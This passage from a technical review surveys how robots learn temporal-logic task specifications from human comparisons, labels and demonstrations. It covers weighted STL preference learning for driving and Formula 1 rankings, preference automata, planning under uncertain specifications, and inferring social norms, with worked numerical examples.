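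Comparisons didn't always reduce the total effort. On seven small automata that researchers often use as a benchmark, Shah and colleagues counted a label as up to eight times the effort of a comparison. At eight times, the learner cut the labels for the fifth automaton from 11.4 to 4.2 with only 9.1 comparisons. For the fourth, it cut them from 16.6 to 6.8 but asked for 84.3 comparisons, so the total effort was equal to about 139 comparisons, against 133 for labels alone. The seventh automaton also took more effort with comparisons, and the other five took less.

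This learner can also recover from some of the person's mistakes. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or prefers a trace they rejected to one they accepted, it finds the conflicting answers and drops them. It then has to ask more questions, and it can't detect a wrong answer that fits all the others.

### What each method asks of the person

| Method | What the teacher provides | Human participants |
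|---|---|---|
| Camacho and McIlraith | A verdict on each proposed formula, with a counterexample if it is wrong | None |
| Roy and Huang | Ten initial labels, a few chosen ones and optional hints | None |
| *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* | Two demonstrations and three verdicts on robot runs | 27 |
| Gavran and colleagues | One sentence, one demonstration and two or three verdicts | None |
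| Linard and Tumova | Labels on signals and a measure of distance from the target | None |
| Shah and colleagues | Comparisons, labels and answers to equivalence queries | None |

The questions can also be hard to answer, because traces that separate similar formulas tend to be borderline cases that the person may never have thought about. The delivery robot's user had to decide at the start whether picking up and delivering in the same moment was acceptable. A program that holds the target formula can answer at once, but a person might reasonably say that it depends, or that it could never happen. Asking only about traces that can occur in the environment removes the impossible cases, but the person may still be undecided about some of the others.

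Roy and Huang's learner accepts "unsure" in reply to its questions about hints, but not when it asks for a label. Forcing a guess is risky because a version space can't recover from a wrong label. The learner could instead accept "unsure" there too and move on to another trace. L\*LM, the method in *Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and Natural Language*, accepts "unsure" from a language model when it asks for labels.

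## Learning from comparisons in driving and Formula 1 data

Asking someone whether a car ride was acceptable reveals little if every ride obeys the traffic rules. The person has to accept them all or make up a personal limit on how late a car may brake. Saying which of two rides was better doesn't require a limit. Demonstrations are a poor substitute for these comparisons because people tend to want an autonomous car to drive differently from the way they drive themselves, as Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) note in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*.

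Shah and colleagues used comparisons to eliminate candidate specifications. In the driving research, the specification is already known, and the comparisons show which acceptable runs a person likes best.

### Adding weights to a formula

A formula alone can't rank two runs that both satisfy it. STL robustness gives each run a number, but the number is the same for every user and ignores some differences that matter to people. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) gives the example of a signal that must rise above 0 within five steps. The signals 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 both have robustness 1, although a user may prefer the first, which rises earlier.

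Their solution, weighted signal temporal logic (WSTL), attaches positive weights to the parts of a formula and to moments in time. The weights don't affect which signals satisfy the formula, only how well each signal scores. In the version that Karagulle and colleagues use, r is the weighted robustness and each w is a weight:

- φ ∧ ψ scores the smaller of w₁r(φ) and w₂r(ψ).
- φ ∨ ψ scores the larger of the two.
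- G φ scores the smallest value of w(t)r(φ, t) over its time interval.
- F φ scores the largest such value.

With a weight of 3 on the first step and 1 on the last, the early signal scores 3 and the late one scores 1.

Weights can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a car must stay at least 2 m from a pedestrian and drive no faster than 10 m/s. The table gives the margin by which three rides meet each rule, and their scores when both weights are 1 and when the speed rule has a weight of 4.

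| Ride | Distance margin | Speed margin | Equal weights | Speed weight of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | −0.5 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Ride B beats ride A with equal weights but loses to it when the speed rule has a weight of 4. Ride C comes too close to the pedestrian and ranks last in both cases. No positive weights could change that. Multiplying a number by a positive weight doesn't change its sign, so the signs of any minimums or maximums taken later don't change either. A ride that breaks the rules therefore always has a negative score, and one that satisfies them with some margin always has a positive score. This guarantee covers only the rules in the formula, so a speeding car could still come first if the designer forgot the speed rule.

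The weights are hard to interpret because their effect depends on whether the rules are met or broken. Raising the weight on speed made speed matter less, because "and" takes the smaller of the weighted values. If a ride breaks both rules, a larger weight on one makes its violation count for more. Mehdipour and colleagues avoid this reversal by using different multipliers for satisfaction and violation. In one of their examples, one rule is twice as important as another, so the normalised weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Meeting the important rule by 0.25 contributes 0.25 × 1/3, or 0.083, and missing it by 0.25 contributes −0.25 × 2/3, or −0.167. A small margin on the important rule, or a violation of it, therefore lowers the score more than the same result on the other rule would. This also helps when the rules conflict, as when a blocked lane forces a car either to cross the obstacle or to leave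 its lane.

### Learning one passenger's weights

Few passengers could write down their own weights, so in 2023 Karagulle and colleagues inferred them from comparisons. They assume that a person prefers the run with the higher weighted robustness. Given a formula and a set of pairs of runs, the learner looks for weights that give the preferred run the higher score in as many pairs as possible. It can't always match every pair, because no weights can fit a preference for an illegal rolling stop over a full stop.

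Multiplying all the outermost weights by the same number multiplies every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Karagulle and colleagues use this to prove that the learner only needs to consider weights up to 1. The search is still difficult because a small change in the weights usually changes no pair's order, and then suddenly changes one. They tried two methods:

- Random sampling draws 1,000 sets of weights and keeps the one that orders the most pairs correctly, with a preference for weights that separate the scores clearly.
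- Gradient-based optimisation replaces the minimum, the maximum and the count of correct pairs with smooth approximations, then adjusts the weights step by step.

Requiring a full stop causes a problem because the condition "speed equals 0" can never have positive robustness, so every legal ride scores 0 regardless of the weights. The researchers replaced this condition with a signal that is +∞ when the car has stopped and −∞ when it has not. The other parts of the formula then determine the scores of the legal rides.

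The driving experiment used 100 simulated legal rides past a stop sign and 100 at a pedestrian crossing. Eight people each compared 50 pairs of rides from each set. In each of ten random splits, the learner trained on 35 of a person's 50 pairs from a set and predicted their preferences for the other 15. The baselines included a support vector machine (SVM), which is a standard classifier, and a Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring a ride rises with its lead in score. Both used general features of the rides, including unweighted robustness.

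| Correct predictions on new pairs | Stop sign | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| WSTL, random sampling | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| WSTL, gradient-based | 72.4% | too slow to finish |
| Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| SVM | 76.7% | 88.7% |

With eight participants, random sampling's lead at the stop sign is too small to mean much, and even at the crossing it is under 3 points. The larger difference was in safety. Using one participant's answers, the researchers tested the models on 100 pairs of stop-sign rides, each with one legal and one illegal ride. The Bradley–Terry model, trained only on legal rides, chose the legal ride in 40% of pairs, and the SVM did so in 31%. After both were also trained on 50 of these pairs, the Bradley–Terry model scored 87% on the other 50 and the SVM scored 100%.

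WSTL necessarily scored 100%, but a designer could get the same result from either of the other models by checking the formula first and ranking only the legal rides. A more distinctive advantage of WSTL is that it combines the rules and preferences in one formula, which existing methods can use to design a controller.

### Fewer questions and inconsistent answers

Participants answered the stop-sign questions twice, and every method's predictions were less accurate for people who contradicted themselves more often. Comparing even 50 pairs could overwhelm participants. A 2024 follow-up by Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a learning algorithm that selects its own questions and allows for mistaken answers.

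The learner starts with many random sets of weights, all equally probable. Each set predicts the answer to a comparison of runs A and B using the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If a set of weights scores A 1 higher than B, it gives a probability of 0.73 that the person will choose A. If the person chooses B, that set's posterior is multiplied by 0.27 before normalisation, which counts against the set but doesn't rule it out. The learner selects the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty, and stops when one set's posterior reaches 99% or it has asked the maximum number of questions.

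This model uses the size of the difference in scores, so doubling every outermost weight makes the simulated person more decisive without changing any ranking. The researchers therefore had to choose a scale, and for the human study they set it so that the model's confidence in every answer was at least 64%. In simulations, scales that made this confidence too high led to weights that fitted the questions already asked but did poorly on the rest.

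With error-free simulated answers, the learner needed a median of 10 questions, compared with about 25 when it chose them at random. With noisy answers and a limit of 12 questions, it still found the right weights in at least 96 of 100 runs per scenario. However, the simulated people were most likely to err when the two rides were almost equally good, so these runs don't test how the learner handles someone who misremembers the first ride or presses the wrong button. The candidate weights also included the right ones. When the researchers left those out, the learned weights matched the simulated person's preferences on 88% of all pairs at the crossing and 83% in an overtaking scenario.

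Eleven people then judged rides from the driver's seat of a simulator. Professional racing drivers had recorded 17 legal rides for each scenario. After at most 12 questions, the learned weights agreed with 94% of the answers used to find them and 79% of the answers to three further questions. Those three compared the highest-scoring ride with the lowest-scoring one, the middle one and a random one, so they mostly test whether the learner found a ride the person likes and don't show whether it ordered the other 16 correctly.

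### Finding the best weights exactly

Random sampling can miss the weights that fit the most comparisons. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, for which solvers can prove that a solution is optimal. Such a program can include both whole-number and fractional variables, but its constraints can't multiply variables together. Nested formulas multiply weights, as in w₁ × w₂ × margin, so the method has to remove these products.

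Logarithms turn the products into sums:

log(w₁ × w₂ × margin) = log w₁ + log w₂ + log margin

The margin is known from the data, so the solver can treat log w₁ and log w₂ as its variables. Logarithms also preserve order, so the minimum and maximum still select the same parts of the formula. But only positive numbers have logarithms, and a run that satisfies the whole formula may still violate parts of it, so some margins may not be positive.

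The method therefore first prunes each run's calculation. Suppose a signal must be between 0 and 5 at some time from 3 to 5, and its values at those times are −1, 4 and 2. The margins are −1, 1 and 2. F takes the maximum, so the violation at time 3 can't determine the score, whatever its weight, and the method removes it. In general, a part is irrelevant if its value is zero or has the opposite sign to the run's score. If the score is negative, the method takes logarithms of absolute values and swaps minimum and maximum.

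Karagulle and colleagues prove that pruning and taking logarithms do not change the best solution. The method also accepts full rankings by splitting them into pairs, so a ranking of 20 runs becomes 190 comparisons. In a small navigation test with five comparisons, reversing one answer changed the path a simulated robot planned.

### Ranking cars at Monza

The Formula 1 experiment used races at Monza. The learner saw the finishing orders from 2021, 2022 and 2024 and had to rank the cars in the 2025 race. The researchers left out 2023 because a false start had shortened the race. Their formula joined five requirements with "and":

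- The car makes progress through the race.
- It starts in position 20 or better.
- It stays within 30 seconds of the car ahead.
- Its adjusted lap times are at most 150 seconds.
- Its pit stops take at most 30 seconds.

The lap-time and gap rules don't apply when cars have to slow down for safety. Some of the limits are very loose. For example, every car on a grid of 20 meets the second limit. The weights therefore have to determine much of the ranking.

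The solver started from the best of 10,000 random sets of weights and ran for up to four hours. The baseline was random sampling alone, repeated 1,000 times. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs of cars put in the right order.

| Formula and cars | Sampling, training | Sampling, 2025 | Solver, training | Solver, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five parts, finishers only | 86.7 | 82.5 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
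| All five parts, all cars | 81.2 | 78.8 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| No lap times, finishers only | 86.7 | 82.5 | 93.9 | 81.7 |
| No lap times, all cars | 81.3 | 78.9 | 90.2 | 64.7 |

The solver always fitted the training races better than sampling did, but it wasn't reliably better on the 2025 test race. With only finishers included, it did slightly worse than the sampling average. With all cars and the full formula, it did 6.5 points better, but the sampling results had a standard deviation of 10.4 points, and there was only one test race. Without lap times, the weights fitted the earlier races well but failed on the 2025 race, which Karagulle and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

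Removing the lap-time rule also raised the solver's training accuracy. This is odd because the full formula should usually be able to fit about as well as the shorter one, since a large weight on a rule that a car satisfies stops that rule from determining the car's score. The solver may have run out of time, or the penalty on large weights may have kept it from choosing them. Either way, the experiment doesn't show the best fit the method can achieve in principle.

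The researchers present the experiment as a proof of concept, not as racing advice. It involves no personal preferences, and the main test gives the model data from the whole race, so adding up each car's lap times would give nearly the right order, apart from penalties and cars that were a lap behind or dropped out. A WSTL formula made of "and" and "always" instead scores a car by its worst weighted moment. A baseline that ranked cars by starting position would have been useful, especially since the learned weights made starting position the most important factor among finishers.

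### Rankings that no weights can produce

If a learner fits someone's comparisons poorly, the person may have been inconsistent, or the formula may be unable to express their ranking. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) examined the second possibility in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*. They call a formula rank-realizable on a set of runs if, for every possible ranking of those runs, some choice of weights produces it.

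The paper's example is the formula x ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ 0, which scores a signal by the smaller of w₁x and w₂y. The four signals are (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8), numbered 1 to 4. The paper lists seven of the 24 possible rankings as achievable, but the correct number appears to be six. Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, and signals 2 and 1 beat signals 3 and 4 respectively exactly when w₂ is larger than w₁. The rankings 3, 2, 1, 4 and 2, 3, 4, 1, both on the paper's list, are therefore impossible, while 3, 2, 4, 1 is possible but missing. The conclusion is the same, since the formula still can't represent the preferences of someone who likes signal 1 best and signal 3 second.

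Joining the formula to a copy of itself with "or" makes all 24 rankings possible, although the new formula accepts the same signals. The two copies contain four inequalities with separate weights, and each can determine the score of a different signal. Joining the copies with "and" doesn't help, because the minimum of two minimums still has only two effective weights.

The main theorem generalises this idea. Suppose some weights give every run the same score, exactly one inequality at one moment determines each run's score, and that inequality is different for each run. Small changes to the weights can then raise or lower each run's score independently, so every ranking is possible. A mixed-integer linear program can check whether such weights exist.

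If the check fails, the formula may still produce every ranking, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. This happened with 12 similar paths for a navigating robot. For the same formula, the researchers proved that some set of 45 signals can be ranked in every order, but those signals may not be paths a robot could physically follow. If a set contains both acceptable and unacceptable runs, no weights can produce every ranking, because the acceptable runs always rank first.

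A designer can therefore rewrite a formula to express more preferences without changing the safety rules. The 2024 driving study similarly added comfort limits that any reasonable ride would meet, only to give the learner more weights to adjust. But a learner that adjusts only weights can't add a consideration that the formula leaves out. If a passenger dislikes sudden steering and nothing in the formula depends on steering, the learner can at best adjust the weight of something correlated with it. An expert still has to write the formula, although Karagulle and colleagues hope to use language models to translate plain-language descriptions into STL.

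### Learning the goals as well as their order

In *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rahmani and Fu (2025) don't fix the formula in advance. In their example, a bee robot pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its supervisor most wants it to start with tulips and then pollinate at least one other type. Next come two goals that the supervisor can't compare: pollinating only tulips, and pollinating two types starting with daisies or orchids. The worst outcome is pollinating nothing, only daisies, or only orchids. The learner isn't given these goals or their number.

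A person comparing two traces can prefer one, find them equally good or be unable to compare them. WSTL can't represent the third answer, because any two scores are comparable.

The result is a preference automaton, whose states have partially ordered ranks instead of being accepting or not. To compare two traces, a program runs both through the automaton and compares the ranks of their final states. An automaton with two ranks, "acceptable" above "unacceptable", is an ordinary specification. Rahmani and Fu use this connection to prove that deciding whether a preference automaton with at most k states fits the data is NP-complete.

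Their algorithm avoids searching for the smallest automaton directly:

1. Put traces in the same group if a chain of "equally good" answers connects them, and order the groups by the stated preferences.
2. Build a tree with a state for every beginning of every trace, and label the end of each trace with its group.
3. Go through the states in order and merge each with an earlier one where possible. Reject a merge if it would force states from different groups together.

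The algorithm runs in polynomial time. If the comparisons are informative enough, it provably returns the smallest automaton with the true preferences. The comparisons must cover every transition of that automaton, reach every state, distinguish each pair of states that should stay separate, and determine the relation between any two traces in the data.

These conditions require a lot of data. Rahmani and Fu generated ten samples of random traces of each size for the bee robot. When they compared each trace with half of the others, the algorithm found the right automaton in 3 of 10 samples of 100 traces and in 9 of 10 samples of 200. A sample of 200 involves at least 10,000 comparisons, while the drivers in the 2023 study found 50 comparisons tiring. The samples of 200 took less than a second to process, so computing time was not the problem. Rahmani and Fu suggest letting a future version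 of the algorithm choose its questions.

The algorithm also assumes that every answer is correct. A person may find ride A as good as B and B as good as C but still prefer A to C, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. The algorithm would put all three rides in one group, which contradicts the preference for A over C. The Bradley–Terry model allows these answers, because A can be slightly better than B and B slightly better than C.

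## Planning when the formula is uncertain

Demonstrations, labels and comparisons often leave a learner with several plausible formulas, but the robot still has to act. The most probable (MAP) formula out of 25 may still be more likely wrong than right, and a robot that follows it ignores the rest. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, plan for the whole posterior instead.

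### Four ways to satisfy a belief

A run either satisfies a formula or violates it, but satisfying a probability distribution over formulas can be defined in more than one way. Shah and colleagues propose four criteria and write each as a reward that the robot receives at the end of a run. Let s(φ) be 1 if the run satisfies φ and −1 if it does not.

- **Most likely:** s(φ\*), where φ\* is the MAP formula.
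- **Maximum coverage:** Σ s(φ), summed over all the formulas.
- **Minimum regret:** Σ P(φ) s(φ), summed over all the formulas.
- **Chance constrained:** Σ P(φ) s(φ), summed only over the most probable formulas. The planner adds formulas in order of probability until their total reaches 1 − δ, and ignores the others.

The name "minimum regret" is a little misleading, because minimax regret in decision theory usually means minimising the worst possible shortfall. Here the robot maximises the probability that its run is acceptable. This probability equals (1 + reward)/2.

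The earlier example with a fork, a bowl and a plate shows how the criteria work. The robot is considering two formulas:

- Plate-first, with probability 0.3: G ¬fork ∧ F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate)
- Plate-optional, with probability 0.7: G ¬fork ∧ F bowl

| Run | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret | Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, then bowl | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
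| Bowl alone | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Any run with the fork | −1 | −2 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

Laying the plate and then the bowl gets the top score under every criterion because it satisfies both formulas. But under "most likely" and "chance constrained", laying only the bowl scores just as well, so the robot has no reason to lay the plate, even though there is a 30% chance that leaving it out is a mistake.

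The criteria no longer all select the same plan if the robot also considers a formula that conflicts with the other two. Suppose "fork-required", F fork ∧ F bowl, has probability 0.45, plate-optional has 0.35, and plate-first has 0.2.

| Run | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret | Chance constrained, δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, then bowl | −1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Bowl alone | −1 | −1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
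| Fork, then bowl | 1 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Now "most likely" and "chance constrained" favour laying the fork, while "maximum coverage" and "minimum regret" favour the plate and the bowl. If fork-required had a probability of 0.6, only maximum coverage would still leave out the fork.

δ limits the total probability of the formulas that the planner ignores, not the chance of failure. In the example, the robot lays the fork when δ = 0.2, even though this has a 55% chance of being wrong. The chance of choosing an unacceptable run stays below δ only if the run satisfies all the formulas that the planner keeps.

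Maximum coverage ignores probabilities, so its choice depends on how the learner lists its candidate formulas. If the list contained the fork-required formula twice in different wordings, the fork run would tie with the plate-and-bowl run.

Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts, and minimum regret when they come from demonstrations. They suggest the other two criteria to save computation when a few formulas have most of the probability. In one of their small simulations, an agent had to avoid one place and visit one of three others, but did not know which of the three. Their probabilities were 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. Under "most likely", the agent always visited the most probable place but not necessarily the others. With δ = 0.3, it always visited the two most probable places, and under maximum coverage and minimum regret it visited all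 three.

### One automaton for all the formulas

The robot can't plan from the current state of the table alone, because a plate and a bowl look the same whichever was placed first. It also needs to remember the past events that affect whether the formulas are satisfied. Formula progression, which Roy and Huang use to find traces on which two formulas disagree, keeps track of this. Shah and colleagues progress all the formulas together, so the robot keeps a list of what each one still requires.

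For plate-first and plate-optional, five lists are possible:

| What the robot has placed | Left of plate-first | Left of plate-optional | Minimum-regret reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | the whole formula | the whole formula | none yet |
| Plate | G ¬fork ∧ F bowl | G ¬fork ∧ F bowl | none yet |
| Plate, then bowl | G ¬fork | G ¬fork | 1.0 |
| Bowl | false | G ¬fork | 0.4 |
| Fork | false | false | −1.0 |

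The run ends when every formula has become true or false, or when only its prohibitions are left, as in the last three rows.

Plate-first has four possible states and plate-optional has three, which would give 12 combinations, but seven of these can't occur. For example, no run can satisfy plate-first and violate plate-optional, because plate-first is the stricter formula. Shah and colleagues exclude the impossible combinations by starting from the initial list and adding only combinations that some sequence of events can reach.

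The result is a reward machine. Pairing its states with the physical states of the world gives an ordinary MDP. The robot's action determines the probabilities of the next physical state, the propositions true in that state determine the next list, and the list determines the reward. Any reinforcement learning method for MDPs can then find a policy without special treatment of temporal logic.

This construction needs runs that can show whether each formula holds. Shah and colleagues therefore allow only formulas that combine requirements a finite run can confirm, such as F bowl, with prohibitions a finite run can refute, such as G ¬fork. The dinner-table template fits this restriction, but the response rule G(pickup → F deliver) does not. No finite run can refute that rule, because a later delivery could still satisfy it, or confirm it, because another pickup would require another delivery.

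In the worst case, the automaton grows exponentially with the number of formulas. Even 25 formulas with only two states each could produce 2²⁵ combinations, or about 34 million. But formulas from the same posterior tend to share many clauses, which keeps the number of reachable combinations much lower.

### Laying the table with 25 candidate formulas

Shah and colleagues tested the planner on their dinner-table data. They chose the posterior from 30 demonstrations because it was the most uncertain. It contained 25 formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most probable. The robot decided which of the eight pieces to place next, and in simulation each attempt had an 80% chance of success.

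The 25 formulas produced an automaton with 3,025 states. Pairing these with the 256 possible arrangements of the table gave an MDP with 774,400 states, although many of the pairs are impossible, such as a full table with every piece still to place. The researchers solved the MDP with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. Because the rules of progression are known, the learner can use one physical action to work out what would have happened from every other automaton state and update all of those estimates at once. This made learning faster and more consistent.

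They then ran the policies for three of the criteria, each 20 times on a robot arm and 20,000 times in simulation. They counted a run as an error if it broke the required order of large plate, small plate and bowl.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Automaton states | Errors on the robot (of 20) | Errors in simulation (of 20,000) | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
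| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most probable formula omitted one of the true ordering constraints. The robot that followed it made errors in about half of the simulated runs, roughly the rate expected if it placed two pieces in a random order.

With δ = 0.3, the planner used only the three most probable formulas, which did not include the true one. It still made just 13 errors, presumably because the second or third formula contained the missing ordering. A planner can therefore behave correctly without the true formula if its formulas together cover the right rules.

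The simulated counts are more informative than the runs on the robot, because 20 runs without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. Caution also reduced variety in the simulations, where minimum regret used only about 29% of the 6,720 acceptable orders, compared with 63% for δ = 0.1 and 73% for δ = 0.3. Shah and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between risk and creativity. The lost variety hardly matters at a dinner table, but a robot that avoids most of the acceptable orders could waste time when the next piece in its planned order is out of reach.

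### Acting cautiously or finding out

In the earlier fork, bowl and plate example, a robot that always chooses the safe plan never learns whether the plate is necessary, because the person's approvals are equally probable under both original formulas. The posterior therefore stays at 0.3 and 0.7.

*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) proves a similar result for an agent that is unsure how its environment works. If two models assign equal probability to everything the agent could observe under its current policy, no amount of data from that policy changes the odds between them. In their example, a freight planner avoids a route for one period after every late delivery. The planner can never learn from its records whether delays on that route persist, but could find out by sending a single shipment straight after a late one. Visiting every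 state isn't enough to tell the models apart either, because the agent may never take the one action that would separate them. Their algorithm finds the missing experiment in time proportional to the size of the two models' combined automaton.

The clause-counting likelihood could make matters worse, because it favors formulas with more clauses and plate-first has one more. If the robot fed its own approved runs back into the learner, five of them would raise the probability of plate-first from 30% to 93%, even though the robot laid the plate first only because it was unsure. The size principle makes sense for examples that a demonstrator draws from the true task, not for runs that the robot chose out of caution.

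*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* avoids the problem by having the robot follow the minimum-regret policy only when nobody is available to judge the runs it is unsure about. The planner does not weigh caution against learning, because no action in the original MDP reveals the true formula, so information has no value there.

For example, suppose the penalty is 0.05 for an unnecessary plate and 1 for an unacceptable dinner. Laying the bowl alone once has an expected penalty of 0.3. With probability 0.7, it reveals that the plate is unnecessary, and the robot avoids the 0.05 penalty at every later dinner. This reduces the expected penalty by 0.035 per dinner, so the experiment is worthwhile if the robot expects to lay the table at least nine more times. If the penalty for an unacceptable dinner were 100, the robot would have to expect more than 850 dinners, and it should ask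 about the run without performing it.

### Rules with little or no probability

None of the four criteria accounts for how bad a violation is. Breaking a rule about hot soup near a child counts the same as breaking one about spoons, so a planner can drop a safety rule merely because the rule is improbable.

Ambiguous instructions show how this could happen. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa et al., 2026) presents a program that translates a sentence into several STL formulas with probabilities. The program keeps up to 40 grammatical analyses of the sentence, turns each into a formula and adds up the scores of those that yield the same formula. "Reach B or reach C while avoiding A" could mean that the robot must avoid A in any case, or only if it goes to C. On 12 test sentences, the program found every reading the researchers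 had identified by hand, but it usually gave the strictest reading a low probability.

Suppose a minimum-regret planner used these probabilities, with the discount factor of 0.95 per step that Shah and colleagues used in their small simulations. If the strict reading has probability p, satisfying only the looser one earns 1 − 2p. Satisfying both after a detour of k extra steps earns 0.95^k relative to the direct route. The longest worthwhile detour is then as follows:

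| Instruction | Probability of the strict reading | Longest worthwhile detour |
|---|---|---|
| Reach B or C while avoiding A, with one time limit | 0.32 | 20 steps |
| Reach B or C while avoiding A, with separate time limits | 0.14 | 6 steps |
| Reach B and then C while avoiding A | 0.01 | none |

In the last case, the robot would enter A on its way to B to save a single step. The 1% comes from the parser's grammatical preferences and doesn't depend on what is in A. If entering A against the person's wishes were 100 times as bad as an unnecessary detour, the detour would be worthwhile at any probability above 1%. A chance-constrained planner with δ = 0.1 would drop the strict reading of the last instruction before planning. Fushimi and colleagues suggest showing people the path each reading would produce, so they can choose before the robot moves.

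Designers can also keep safety rules out of the posterior by fixing them in advance, though this protects only the rules they thought to write down. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* takes this approach, then plans for worst-case behavior from the environment, such as a school of fish that keeps moving away from an underwater robot.

A rule that appears in none of the candidate formulas has no influence on the planner. The true formula was among the 25 candidates in the dinner-table test, but this isn't guaranteed in general, and repeated demonstrations can lead the learner to assign high probability to the wrong formulas. The planner uses the resulting posterior as if it were correct. A reward of 1 under minimum regret therefore means that a run satisfies every candidate formula, but the candidates may not include the one the person has in mind.

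### Uncertainty about the task and about the world

Much recent work on planning with temporal logic assumes that the formula is known and the world is uncertain. In Taheri and Aksaray's *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (2025), a robot must visit region 1 and then region 2 but has only probabilities for where they are. The robot in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) keeps a belief about the effects of its actions. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), unreliable sensors leave the robot unsure how much of the task it has completed.

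The mathematics resembles that of PUnS, but the evidence that would resolve the uncertainty is different. A robot can find region 1 by looking for it, but to learn whether someone wants the plate first, it has to rely on what people do and say. Even they may not have a complete answer. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes "empirical uncertainty" about facts from "specification uncertainty", which designers have about their own preferences until they have taken the time to spell them out. The paper applies the idea to reward functions, but it fits formulas equally well.

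Some newer systems act while unsure of the task, although they mostly represent it with something simpler than a temporal logic formula. *MIGU* (2026) combines a spoken instruction with a pointing gesture and keeps a belief about which object or region the person means. It acts or asks a yes-or-no question, depending on the expected reward and the penalty for asking. In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026), the robot has to infer what counts as success while it explores. Looking around helps here because the method assumes that the missing information is visible somewhere in the environment. The robot approximates its belief about both the goal and the world, since an exact belief would take too much computation.

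Work that does use formulas tends not to plan under a posterior. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) translates an instruction into a single LTL formula with a statistical guarantee of correctness, and leaves planning to other methods. Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, plan for several LTLf objectives that the robot may be unable to achieve together. One version of their method commits in advance to as many objectives as it can guarantee, and another uses opportunities that arise during the run.

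A planner could give such a method candidate formulas as its objectives, which would amount to maximum coverage. But in the problem Cao and colleagues study, the person wants every objective, so achieving two out of three is a partial success. If the three are instead alternative guesses about one task, a run that satisfies two of them but violates the true one has failed.

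## Inferring social and moral norms from behaviour

So far, the learner has tried to find out what one person wants. But many everyday rules are shared expectations, such as washing a borrowed cup or keeping quiet in a library. People rarely write these rules down, so a newcomer has to infer them by watching others, who are pursuing their own goals and sometimes break the rules.

### Norms as temporal formulas

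Many norms start to apply when something happens and stop applying later. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, define a conditional norm by a condition that triggers it, a state that it forbids or requires, and a deadline. A shared kitchen might have one of each kind:

- **Prohibition:** after someone mops the floor, nobody may walk on it until it is dry. G(mopped → (¬walk ∧ ¬X(¬dry U walk)))
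- **Obligation:** anyone who uses a cup must wash it before leaving. G(use → ¬(¬wash U (leave ∧ ¬wash)))

The simpler formula G(use → F wash) would let people leave and come back to wash the cup the next day. It would also require someone who never leaves to wash the cup eventually, whereas the version with a deadline would not.

Dell'Anna and colleagues want to design norms, so they label each run by whether it met some objective, such as avoiding collisions. Drivers can't directly obey a rule against colliding, so a norm might prohibit speeding instead. Deciding whether any single conditional norm fits a set of labelled traces is NP-complete. Some sets have no such norm. For example, no conditional norm allows "queue, pay, leave" but prohibits "queue, queue, pay, leave", because conditional norms can't count repetitions.

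Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, add a practical reason for explicit formulas. When people blame a robot for something, it has to be able to name the norm it was following. Kasenberg and Scheutz also want robots to learn new norms from a single spoken instruction.

### Scoring a formula by how much a demonstrator violates it

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, look for LTL formulas that a demonstrator violates less than an agent acting at random would. A yes-or-no test is too crude for this, because a kitchen that is dirty for a minute and one that is dirty forever both violate "always clean". They therefore count how many moments a judge would have to ignore for the rest of the trace to satisfy the formula:

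Viol(φ, τ) = min Σ γ^t

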